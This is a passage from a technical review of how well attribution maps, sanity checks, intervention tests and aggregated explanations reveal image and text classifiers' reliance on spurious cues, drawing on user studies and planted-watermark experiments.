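| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a hint, people who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4, and people who saw any of the explanations gave it a 3. The explanations reduced support for the model but left people undecided. With a hint, only the people who saw TCAV scores rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2.

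These results include ratings of the sound model, which the wolf experiment lacked. The ranking of training images reduced support for the sound model as much as for the faulty one, so it made people more cautious without helping them tell the two apart. Similarly, the hint lowered the ratings of both models by one point among people who saw TCAV scores, so the difference between the models stayed the same. These people may therefore have rejected the faulty model as much out of general suspicion as because they understood it better.

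Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is effective when people don't know the cue. That is right if a model is deployed unless reviewers reject it, because without a hint no group had a median below 3, and the faulty model would be deployed whatever explanation people saw. But some explanations would help if the deployer required positive support, such as a median of at least 4. Groups with SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores would then approve the sound model and hold back the faulty one, while the group without explanations would approve both.

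I would be wrong to lean on one point of a five-point scale, though.

People who were given a hint and saw only predictions rated the faulty model one point higher than the sound one, so a one-point difference can arise when people have no useful information about the models.

### Comparing two image models

People might do better if they could compare two image models, as the crowd workers did with text. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested this with two models for detecting buses and trains. They trained one on correctly labelled images and the other on data in which every image labelled as containing a bus or train showed a car, van or truck. Participants, all with some machine-learning experience, studied 32 examples of both models' predictions. They then answered 15 questions about which model to deploy at a station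 or which was more likely to classify a given image correctly.

The researchers used SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps, and made ideal maps using hand-written rules. If a model detected a bus or train, its ideal map highlighted a vehicle where there was one, and otherwise some other object. If both models gave the same answer, the more confident model's map was brighter. The difference between the two ideal maps therefore always indicated the correct choice.

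| Explanation | Maps with the examples only | Maps with the examples and the questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Ideal maps | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without explanations answered 67.8% of the questions correctly, and no other group's accuracy differed significantly from theirs after a correction for multiple comparisons. Even the ideal maps, which revealed the answer, improved accuracy by only 7.8 percentage points when people could see them during the questions.

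This is weak evidence that maps are useless, because the study divided only 42 people among seven groups of five to seven. The published margin of error for the group without explanations is 9.7 points, which is what 90 independent answers would give. Those answers came from only six people, whose abilities probably differed, so the real uncertainty is larger. The study could easily have missed a ten-point improvement.

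The participants' written comments are more informative about what went wrong. Five of the 12 people who saw ideal maps mentioned that one model mistook cars and other vehicles for buses or trains, compared with one of the six who saw no maps. The maps seem to have helped some people describe the fault but not apply that knowledge to particular images. Others saw patterns that were not there; one concluded from the ideal maps that a model "looks for long horizontal smears", but this was not one of the rules used to produce the maps.

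In a second task, participants predicted whether a model would change its answer after the researchers blurred part of an image. The simplest pattern was that blurring did not change the answer if the model had found no bus or train. Five of the six people without explanations described this pattern, but only three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. The detailed maps may have distracted them from a pattern they could have seen from the predictions alone.

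### Knowing what a highlighted region means

Colin and colleagues' other two tasks help explain why maps work in some experiments and fail in others. In one, people learned to predict how a model sorted leaves into two plant families that cannot be told apart by shape. People without maps correctly predicted 70.1% to 78.6% of the model's answers, depending on the test, while people with plain gradient maps predicted 82.4% to 88.7%. Few of them probably knew the botany, but the maps directed them to details such as the veins and the leaf margin.

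In the other task, the model had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. None of the six attribution methods helped significantly. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which parts of an image affect the model's decision, but not which features of those parts matter. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, the reader still doesn't know whether the model responds to their size, shape or colour. Consistent with this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The idea is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three tasks.

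Snow and a text tag in the corner of a photograph are easy cues by this standard, because once people see where the cue is, they also know what it is. A cue in the animal's colour or texture would be much harder to recognise, because the map would highlight the animal, as it should for a sound model. Background blur is difficult for another reason. In their computed comparisons, Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps often failed to highlight it at all.

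Colin and colleagues describe another team's experiment on whether explanations help people identify the attributes that bias a classifier. The researchers used artificial images and knew exactly which attributes these were. Neither concept-based explanations nor counterfactual images, which show what would have to change for the classifier to decide differently, helped people identify the attributes better than they could with no explanation.

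The best method also depended on the task. Plain gradient maps were among the least useful for wolves and huskies and the most useful for leaves. Grad-CAM was the most useful for wolves and huskies but did not help significantly with leaves. A deployer who doesn't know what kind of cue to expect therefore has good reason to show reviewers more than one kind of map.

People's prior knowledge of the subject also affects how well they judge. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 people without special expertise decided whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. About half judged labels from ImageNet, which includes many everyday objects, and the rest judged dog breeds. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence in it, and most also saw an explanation. The researchers had altered some of the images very slightly to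 make the classifier fail.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the model's confidence in its answer. On ImageNet, neither its maps nor Grad-CAM's helped people significantly more than a map of the most conspicuous object, which another network produced without any information about the classifier. Three similar training images with the predicted label helped significantly more than Grad-CAM. With dog breeds, the Extremal Perturbation maps and the similar images both made people significantly less accurate than no explanation did. Most people can see that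 a bird is not a lorikeet when they compare it with three lorikeets, but few know enough to tell two similar dog breeds apart.

Expertise in machine learning does not obviously make up for this. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.00% of the time, while the six who saw similar images were right 76.67% of the time. These groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign in the results that experts benefit more from the maps.

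The participants judged single predictions rather than the model, so the experiment is relevant to a deployment review mainly as evidence of how much people can learn from a map they lack the knowledge to interpret.

### Accepting a plausible explanation

People may not count it against a model even when a map clearly highlights the wrong thing. Chu and colleagues asked 1,058 crowd workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most participants also saw the guess of a fairly accurate model, and some saw a map presented as an explanation of that guess. The map came from the same model, from a second model that had learned to use the brightness of the background, or from a program that placed random highlights near the edge of the photograph.

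Seeing the model's guess reduced the average error from 10.0 years to 8.4. When a map was added, the average error was 8.0 years with genuine maps, 8.5 with background maps and 8.7 with random maps, none of which differed significantly from the guess alone. The average error was also 8.0 years in a group that saw no map but had the model presented to them as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a picture of a robot.

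The faulty maps did not significantly reduce people's trust either. The researchers measured trust by how close a person's guess was to the model's. Participants also rated whether the explanations were easy to understand and reasonable, giving the genuine maps 5.37 out of 7, the background maps 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. One person who saw faulty maps noticed that the model had recognised faces badly, but added that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

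That was a reasonable way to guess ages, because the predictions came from a good model, but it would be a serious mistake in a deployment review. A model that relies on a spurious cue is usually right on held-out data, so its answers will also seem mostly correct, and the maps may be the only sign that something is wrong. Hiding the model's accuracy made no significant difference when Chu and colleagues tried it with the background and random maps.

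Written explanations may be even more persuasive. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read X-rays, but were not specialist radiologists, judged a model's findings on chest X-rays. Each judged 80 images: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The model was right about 70% of the images. Three radiologists separately rated how much of each explanation was factually correct.

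Written explanations led to significant over-reliance, meaning people accepted the model's advice when it was wrong. Adding a map reduced this effect, and the combination was the most useful kind of explanation overall. The over-reliance probably arose partly because the model chose a finding first and then generated text to fit it, in the style of real radiology reports. A wrong finding could therefore come with a fluent justification that mentioned things actually present in the X-ray.

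Explanations with many errors made people less accurate when the model's finding was right, but factually correct explanations misled people into accepting findings that were wrong. In one case, the model incorrectly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and participants who saw its explanations, which the radiologists rated highly, were more likely to agree with it. A reviewer who checks only whether an explanation is true of the image can make the same mistake, because a true statement about the lungs may not be what the decision was based on.

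Nguyen and colleagues found a similar tendency with dog breeds. On images altered to fool the classifier, people did best when they saw only the label and confidence score. Adding a map or similar training images tended to make them accept the wrong label. The maps often highlighted much of the dog's body, which is compatible with almost any breed.

### Setting up the reviewers' task

These experiments suggest asking reviewers which cues the model seems to use before asking whether to deploy it, although none of them tested a complete deployment review. In the wolf experiment, 25 of 27 students named the cue after seeing explanations, and in the bus and train experiment some people described the fault correctly but still chose the wrong model. The deployer can also check a named cue with an intervention test, which isn't possible with a rating of 3 out of 5.

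Reviewers should also read explanations together rather than one at a time. In a study by Im and colleagues, when participants had maps only for the examples, 7 of 18 said they compared new images with similar examples. When participants also had maps for the questions, only 1 of 18 said this, and some described only how they read each map. A page of maps in which the snow is bright and the wolves are dark is harder to explain away than a single map of a wolf in snow.

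A deployer can test the reviewers by including other models in the review without saying which is which. One should be trained to rely on a known cue, and another should be as sound as the developers can make it. The deployer can then estimate how often reviewers notice a fault in the first and how often they raise a false alarm about the second. These estimates are rough when the panel is small. If all ten reviewers notice the planted cue, the deployer can be 95% confident only that at least 74% of similar reviewers would. If all of 30 reviewers notice it, the 74% rises to 90%.

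The planted cue should resemble the faults the deployer is worried about. Even if every reviewer notices a hospital tag, they may still miss a blurred background. A cue the deployer thought to plant is also probably easier to notice than one nobody has thought of.

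## Testing whether an explanation reflects what the model uses

A reviewer can interpret an attribution map correctly and still misjudge the model, because the map may be misleading. A map has a false highlight if it marks a cue that the model does not use, and a reviewer who trusts the map will then suspect a sound model. A map misses a cue if it does not highlight one that the model uses, and the reviewer may then approve a faulty model. To measure how often either error happens, researchers need to know in advance which cues a model uses, so they usually plant a cue in the training data.

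### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps can distinguish a watermark that a model uses from one that it doesn't. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark near the top of the image appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it helped to predict the class. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, one for each combination of five random splits of the photographs and five sets of starting weights.

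The table gives each group's average AUC for telling dogs from cats.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded images | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced images | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks trained on confounded images clearly used the watermark, because their AUC fell from 0.923 to 0.790 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. The networks trained on balanced images did about equally well on all three tests, so the watermark seems to have had little influence on which class they chose.

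If attribution maps reflected this difference, they would give the watermark much more importance in the confounded networks. Clark and colleagues made maps with integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (which uses gradients to approximate Shapley values) and Deconvolution (an older method that sends signals back through the layers in reverse). They applied all five to the same test photographs with and without the watermark, and calculated its relative importance:

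relative importance = (average importance per watermark pixel) / (average importance per pixel in the whole image).

A value of 1 means that the watermark is no more important than the rest of the image. These are the averages for cat photographs with the watermark:

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
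| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter, no model | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the watermark, the same area of the same photographs scored between 0.99 and 1.24. Every method therefore highlighted the watermark when it was present, whether or not the network had learned to use it. An edge filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model, gave the watermark about as much importance as most of the maps did. The watermark covers about 12% of the image, but with LRP-ε it received about 24% of the total importance in the confounded networks and 21% in the balanced ones, a difference too small to see by looking at a map.

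Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in relative importance each factor explained. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε). Whether the training was confounded or balanced explained 2% or 3%. These low percentages probably understate the difference a reviewer would see, because the calculation includes photographs without the watermark, on which the maps barely differed. Even in the table, which leaves those photographs out, the confounded averages are at most 19% higher than the balanced ones.

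### Brightness can hide a cue as well as highlight it

The researchers then reversed the colour coding, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and trained the networks again. The pictures looked the same and the networks were just as accurate. However, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, even in the confounded networks that used it. Changing how the images were stored had made the methods miss a watermark they previously highlighted.

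This fits how some of these methods depend on a baseline. A light watermark is far from a zero baseline under the usual coding but close to it under the reversed coding. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark after the reversal, so they seem to respond more to its edges.

A second experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on it had an AUC of 0.968 on similar images and 0.643 when lightness no longer predicted the class, so they relied heavily on lightness. But the importance that four of the five methods assigned to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was. Light pictures scored higher than dark ones, although darkness was just as informative. The fifth method, deconvolution, responded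 to the changes in lightness only in the confounded networks, as a good method should, but the effect was small.

### Limits of the watermark result

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every importance score, so evidence for "dog" and evidence against it counted the same. In a confounded network, the watermark should consistently favour "dog", while in a balanced one it may favour neither class. Maps that keep the sign might therefore separate the two kinds of network better. The experiment also used only small convolutional networks and each method's default settings, and did not test LIME or Grad-CAM.

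Some of the highlights may also be more accurate than they seem. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, with an AUC of 0.847 on the confounded images compared with 0.898 on clean ones. The unfamiliar watermark must have changed their outputs, so a map that highlights it is partly right. Even a balanced network may legitimately use the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the ear or muzzle underneath. Statisticians call a feature a suppressor if it carries no information about the class but helps to clean up a feature that does. Clark and colleagues point out that "correcting" a network that uses the watermark in this way could make it less accurate. A highlight can therefore correctly show what a network uses without being a good reason to reject the network.

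A small demonstration in Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) had the opposite result. He trained one network on ordinary pictures of cats and cars, and another on pictures in which every car had a white square in the corner. On test images with the square, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the square 100% of the time for the network that relied on it and 0% for the other network. For a plain gradient map, the figures were 96% and 0%. The square predicted the class perfectly in training, and he measured only the brightest point's location, so a reviewer might do better when the cue is strong and when looking at the brightest point. But he trained only one network of each kind, and the book is a set of lecture notes that its preface describes as largely written by an AI model, so the demonstration deserves much less weight than an experiment with 75 networks.

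The horse tag finding still holds because it never depended on the maps alone. By the standard of Clark and colleagues, a bright tag on a map was weak evidence, since a tag has sharp edges and would probably stand out whether or not the classifier used it. But pasting the tag onto a picture of a car changed the classifier's answer to "horse", which could not have happened if the classifier did not use the tag.

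### Measuring false alarms and missed cues

Adebayo and colleagues, whose study of how people rate models appears above, also compared maps by computer. In one task, models assigned X-rays of children's hands to one of five age groups. They trained some models on ordinary X-rays and others on X-rays in which a hospital tag, "MGH", marked the group before puberty. Their three measures all use the structural similarity index, which is 1 for two identical images and close to 0 for two unrelated ones, and differ only in which maps they compare.

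| Measure | One map | The other map | A high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | reliant model, image with the cue | ideal map that marks only the cue | the method can show the cue |
| Cause for concern | reliant model, image without the cue | sound model, same image | the reviewer sees nothing unusual |
| False alarm | sound model, image with the cue | reliant model, same image | the sound model looks faulty |

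A good method would score high on the known-cue measure and low on the other two. Adebayo and colleagues describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows their results for the hand X-rays, first with the tag and then with a less visible cue, a slight blur of the background. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels.

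| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

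All four methods could show the tag when the model relied on it and the image contained it, but they also tended to show it when the model did not rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the sound models' maps of tagged images with the ideal map for a model that uses only the tag, and found similarities between 0.46 and 0.61. On dog photographs with a tag, the plain gradient maps of sound models resembled that ideal map more closely (0.76) than those of reliant models did (0.71). This agrees with the watermark experiment, although the methods and models were mostly different.

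A map can also miss a cue that is in the image. None of the maps resembled the ideal map for blur, with similarity of at most 0.21 on the hand X-rays and 0.35 on any task. A blurred background has few edges for a map to mark, and it surrounds the object rather than being a separate object.

The results on cause for concern are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a reviewer who has only images without the tag would not notice anything wrong. The high similarity of 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports this, but the values for the other three methods are between 0.35 and 0.39, which is only weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. Although the maps of the reliant and sound models differed, a reviewer might still not recognise the fault. Two sound models with different starting weights may also produce different maps, and a reviewer judging one model has no sound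 model for comparison. The conclusion is probably right for human reviewers, but these values are not strong evidence for it.

Based on the known-cue results, they advise reviewers to check a suspected cue by making maps of images that contain it and explaining the class that the cue is supposed to predict.

### Information that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) disputes the conclusion that maps are ineffective when the cue is unknown. It first criticises the three measures. In a test with simple shapes, a map of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure and an ideal map scored 1.000, so it is hard to say what counts as a good score.

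They replaced the human reviewer with a trained classifier that takes a map and predicts whether the model behind it relies on the cue. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, then used maps from 140 of them to train the classifier and maps from the other 60 to test it. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of artificial shapes and 99% to 100% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it was almost as accurate when the image did not contain the cue and belonged to an unrelated class, even though people can see nothing unusual in those maps.

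This is good evidence that reliance on a cue can leave traces throughout a model's maps. It does not contradict the finding that people miss unknown cues, because the classifier had learned from 70 models that relied on exactly that cue, and Cardozo and colleagues themselves say that people often cannot see the traces. A deployer who knows a cue well enough to train 70 faulty models on it can simply add the cue to some images and see how the system responds. The method would be more useful if a classifier trained on some cues could recognise reliance on others, but the experiment did not test that, and it used simple artificial shapes, which are much easier than photographs.

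### How much a highlight should change the reviewer's mind

The value of a highlight depends on how often maps also highlight the cue for models that don't use it. Suppose that 10% of models use a certain watermark, and that maps highlight it in 90% of those models and in 70% of the rest. Among 1,000 models, the numbers would be:

| | Map highlights the watermark | Map does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
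| Model uses it | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Model does not use it | 630 | 270 | 900 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

Of the 720 models whose maps highlight the watermark, 90 (12.5%) use it. A highlight therefore raises the probability that a model uses the watermark only from 10% to 12.5%, even though the method highlights it in nine of ten models that use it. If maps highlighted the watermark in only 10% of the models that do not use it, a highlight would raise the probability to 50%. In the original example, the absence of a highlight is somewhat more informative, because it lowers the probability to 3.6% (10 of 280 models).

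Reading more maps from the same model would not help much. If a watermark stands out on one map because of its sharp edges, it will stand out on the others for the same reason, so the repeated highlights are not independent evidence.

An intervention test is much more informative if it rarely flags a model wrongly. Suppose it detects 95% of models that use the watermark and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Among the 720 models with a highlight, it would flag about 86 of the 90 that use the watermark and 13 of the 630 that don't. A flagged model would have an 87% chance of using the watermark.

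### Randomised-weight checks

Before relying on an explanation method, a deployer can check whether its maps depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the simple test of replacing the trained weights with random ones and making the maps again. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a map that hardly changes cannot explain what the network learned. In the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so any change in the weights changes a gradient-based explanation.

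For this check, the tester can randomise all the weights at once, randomise the layers one after another until none of the training remains, or randomise only one layer. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also describes a related check, in which the tester trains a second model on the same images with shuffled labels. This model can only memorise the images, so its maps should differ from those of the properly trained one. For both checks, the tester can compare the maps using the structural similarity index or a correlation between pixel rankings.

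According to the same review, guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed the original checks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. For integrated gradients, randomizing the last layer was enough to bring the rank correlation between the original and new maps close to zero.

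The outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) placed two objects in each image, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one model to recognise the shape and another the digit. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those for a random model. An image with only one object may be a poor test, since maps for trained and random models can both show the object's outline. A deployer should therefore test a method on images with several objects before rejecting it.

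Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a method can depend on the weights in general and still be a poor guide to one particular cue. Integrated gradients change when the weights are randomized, but they assigned the watermark nearly the same importance in networks that used it and networks that had no reason to.

### The intervention test

An intervention test requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so a deployer can run it on a purchased system. The procedure has six steps.

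1. Write down the cue, the class it is supposed to predict, and the result that would count as reliance.
2. Collect images that do not contain the cue and that the model assigns to some other class.
3. Add the cue to each image, leave everything else as it was, and run the model again.
4. Make control edits to the same images, which resemble the real edit but do not add the cue.
5. Take images that do contain the cue, remove it, and count how many decisions change.
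6. Calculate the margin of error from the paired results.

Steps 2 and 3 produce the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues defined. For a model f, a cue c and the class j that the cue predicts, it is

spurious score = P[ f(x with c) = j, given that x lacks c and f(x) ≠ j ].

The score is the share of images that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added, counting only images that the model had put in another class. Suppose a deployer has 300 photographs of animals on bare ground that the model classifies as huskies. After she adds snow to the ground, the model classifies 264 of them as wolves, so the score is 264 / 300 = 0.88, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.04. She doesn't need to know the correct labels, because the score depends only on the model's decisions before and after the cue is added.

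The controls show which part of the edit changed the decisions. If the deployer covers the ground with pale sand instead and only 18 of the 300 photographs (6%) change to "wolf", the cause is unlikely to be the editing or the pale colour. If 250 change, the model probably responds to any light ground, and a repair that targets snow alone would fail. DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches between X-rays for the same purpose. Running the edited images through a model known to be sound also helps. If that model also changes its answers to "wolf", the editing software may have altered the animals.

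### Making the edits realistic

Edited images should look like images the model could encounter. If the deployer greys out a tag, the grey rectangle itself may change the model's output. If she pastes a tag into the middle of an image, the output may not change even though the model relies on tags in the corner. She should copy the cue from a real image and keep its usual size, position and contrast.

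A deployer cannot paste some cues, such as a patient's posture, into an image. A generative model can edit these cues, but *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) notes that an edited X-ray can satisfy the request and still alter another finding or move a support device. That paper's method uses a mask to combine the generated image with the original, which limits where the edit can take effect. Realism alone does not guarantee a good test either, because, according to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), a highly realistic image may obscure the evidence the classifier used.

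A useful control is to have the generator rebuild each image without editing it. If rebuilding alone changes many decisions, the deployer cannot attribute an edit's effect to the cue. In *PRISM* (2025), which describes an editor for medical images, rebuilding an X-ray this way barely changed a classifier's outputs.

Generated images can also suggest cues to test. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows a search for the smallest change that would make a classifier detect a smile. In one image, the search made a watermark more opaque and left the mouth unchanged. A deployer could then add that watermark to other images of faces and calculate the spurious score.

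### Removing the cue

Adding a cue and removing it can produce different results, so the deployer should do both. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* added a small patch to a growing share of the dog images in a training set. As that share rose, the model became less accurate on ships with the patch, which the spurious score would detect, and on dogs without the patch. A deployer who only added the patch to ships would miss the drop in accuracy on dogs.

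Removing a cue can also make a model look better than it is. The horse classifier relied on hurdles as well as the tag, so removing the tag from a photograph with both might not change the classification. The deployer should remove suspected cues separately and then together. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses cues that change position or occur only in some images by intervening on the regions that maps mark in each image and testing whether the model's performance changes.

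A model may not use a cue that predicts the label in its training data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes sound classifiers trained on recordings in which a target sound came with a particular background, such as birds with wind or dogs with a clock. The researchers tested each model with and without the background and checked the difference with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing results, with repetition, and recalculates the difference each time to see how much it varies. Four of the five models did significantly worse without the background. The model trained on dogs with a clock showed no sign of the shortcut, since removing the clock made no significant difference to how well it recognized dogs.

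### Reading the spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues classed a model as reliant if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class they tested. They chose these cut-offs to get clear examples for an experiment, and a model under review may well fall between them. A score of 0.40 means that adding the cue changes 40% of the decisions it could change. That would be a serious fault in a medical system, even though the model would not be classed as reliant.

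The number of images matters most for low scores. If the deployer adds the cue to 10 images and no decision changes, the true score could still be as high as 0.26 at 95% confidence. With 29 images and no changes, she can conclude it is below 0.1.

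## Averaging attributions across many decisions

An intervention test can confirm that a system relies on a cue, but someone has to suspect the cue first. Combining many explanations might reveal a cue that a reviewer would never notice in individual maps. The simplest way to combine them is to average each feature's scores, but different ways of averaging can rank the same features in opposite orders.

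### Three averages

Let Wᵢⱼ be the score of feature j in decision i, with 0 where the feature does not occur. There are N decisions, and the feature occurs in nⱼ of them. Three common summaries are:

signed mean = (1/N) Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ

mean absolute value = (1/N) Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|

mean where present = (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|

The table applies them to 100 invented photographs. All scores are for the class "wolf", so a negative score is evidence for "husky".

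| Feature | Scores | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Mean where present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 0.1 in all 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ground | +0.4 in 50 with snow, −0.4 in 50 without | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Watermark | 0.6 in 5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Fence | 0.7 in 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.70 |

The signed mean completely hides the ground's effect, although the ground affects every decision four times as much as the coat does. Whether it does so depends on which class the software explains. If the software always explained the predicted class, and the ground always supported that prediction, snow would score +0.4 for "wolf", bare earth would score +0.4 for "husky", and the signed mean would be 0.40.

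The mean absolute value ranks the ground first but still puts the watermark below the coat, because 95 zeros dilute the watermark's five high scores. Averaging only over the photographs where a feature is present corrects this, but it ranks the fence highest based on a single photograph, whose score may be noise. A deployer who uses this average should report next to it how many photographs contain each feature.

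Popular software, including the SHAP package for Python, ranks features by mean absolute value. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten experienced developers, and all ten used such rankings, although some knew that they can hide a rare but influential feature. The researchers compared this average with three other summaries:

- the range, which is the highest score minus the lowest
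- the typical range, which is the 95th percentile minus the 5th
- the share of decisions in which the feature is among the three with the largest absolute scores

They tried all four on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain had the third-highest mean absolute attribution, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a mean absolute attribution of 0.43 but was among the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses.

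The range is also useful in a deployment review. In the table of wolves and huskies, it is 0.6 for the watermark and 0 for the coat. But a single odd photograph can distort it as easily as it can distort the mean where present. The typical range avoids this by ignoring extremes, so it is 0 for any watermark that appears in fewer than 5% of the photographs.

Seven of the developers then examined a model with all four rankings. Five looked for features on which the rankings disagreed, which seems a good way to find something to investigate. One developer found a group of patients whose diastolic blood pressure was recorded as below 20, probably because the value was missing or mistyped. The developers also became less sure that they understood the model, and some worried about the extra time. All seven had seen the usual ranking first, so a second look at the same model may account for part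 of the change.

### Why totals favour common features

SP-LIME's importance score is the square root of a feature's total absolute score, so a word can have a high importance just because it occurs often. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) compares this score with two alternatives. Its approach, GALE, is unrelated to the method of the same name in *Topological Representations of Local Explanations* (2022).

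One alternative is the mean where present. The other, homogeneity-weighted importance, reduces the importance of a word that matters to many classes. For each class c, it takes the square root of the word's total absolute score in documents that the model assigns to c, and divides it by the sum of these square roots over all classes. The resulting shares p_c add up to 1. Their entropy, H = −Σ p_c log p_c, is 0 if the word matters to only one class and highest if it matters equally to all. The new importance is

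[1 − (H − Hmin) / (Hmax − Hmin)] × I,

where I is SP-LIME's importance, and Hmin and Hmax are the lowest and highest entropies of any word.

Suppose the word "the" has a total score of 16 in each of two classes, and "church" has 9 in one class and 0 in the other. SP-LIME's importance is √32 ≈ 5.66 for "the" and √9 = 3 for "church". Because the score for "the" is split evenly between the classes, its entropy is the highest possible and its weighted importance is 0. The weighted importance of "church" is still 3.

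The researchers tested the rankings on a network that labels review sentences as positive or negative and another that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They removed words from each document in the order of the global ranking and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For up to K removed words, the measure is

(1 / (K + 1)) Σₖ [f(x) − f(x without its k top-ranked words)],

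with k running from 0 to K, averaged over all documents. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.3, the measure for K = 2 is (0 + 0.3 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.3.

Removing words in order of SP-LIME's importance did only slightly better than removing them at random, and no better for the first few words. Both alternatives did clearly better. The mean where present was slightly ahead on the two-class task, and homogeneity weighting was ahead on the 20-topic task. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the mean fell behind on the 20 topics because each explanation covers only the predicted class. A word that decides whether a post is about hockey may also occur in posts on other topics, where its low scores reduce its average.

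Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, found almost the opposite. They used a method called Anchor, which keeps one word of a document, replaces others at random, and marks the word as an anchor if the model's prediction usually stays the same. The marks are noisy, so a word that occurs thousands of times will collect many false ones. Adding up the marks therefore favours such words, while averaging them favours a word that occurs once and happens to be marked.

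Their own summary compares a word's share of all anchors with its share of all other word occurrences. If the analyst assumes that half of the anchors are wrong, the score is

2 × (share of anchors) − (share of non-anchors).

Consider an invented collection of 100,000 words, of which 4,000 are anchors:

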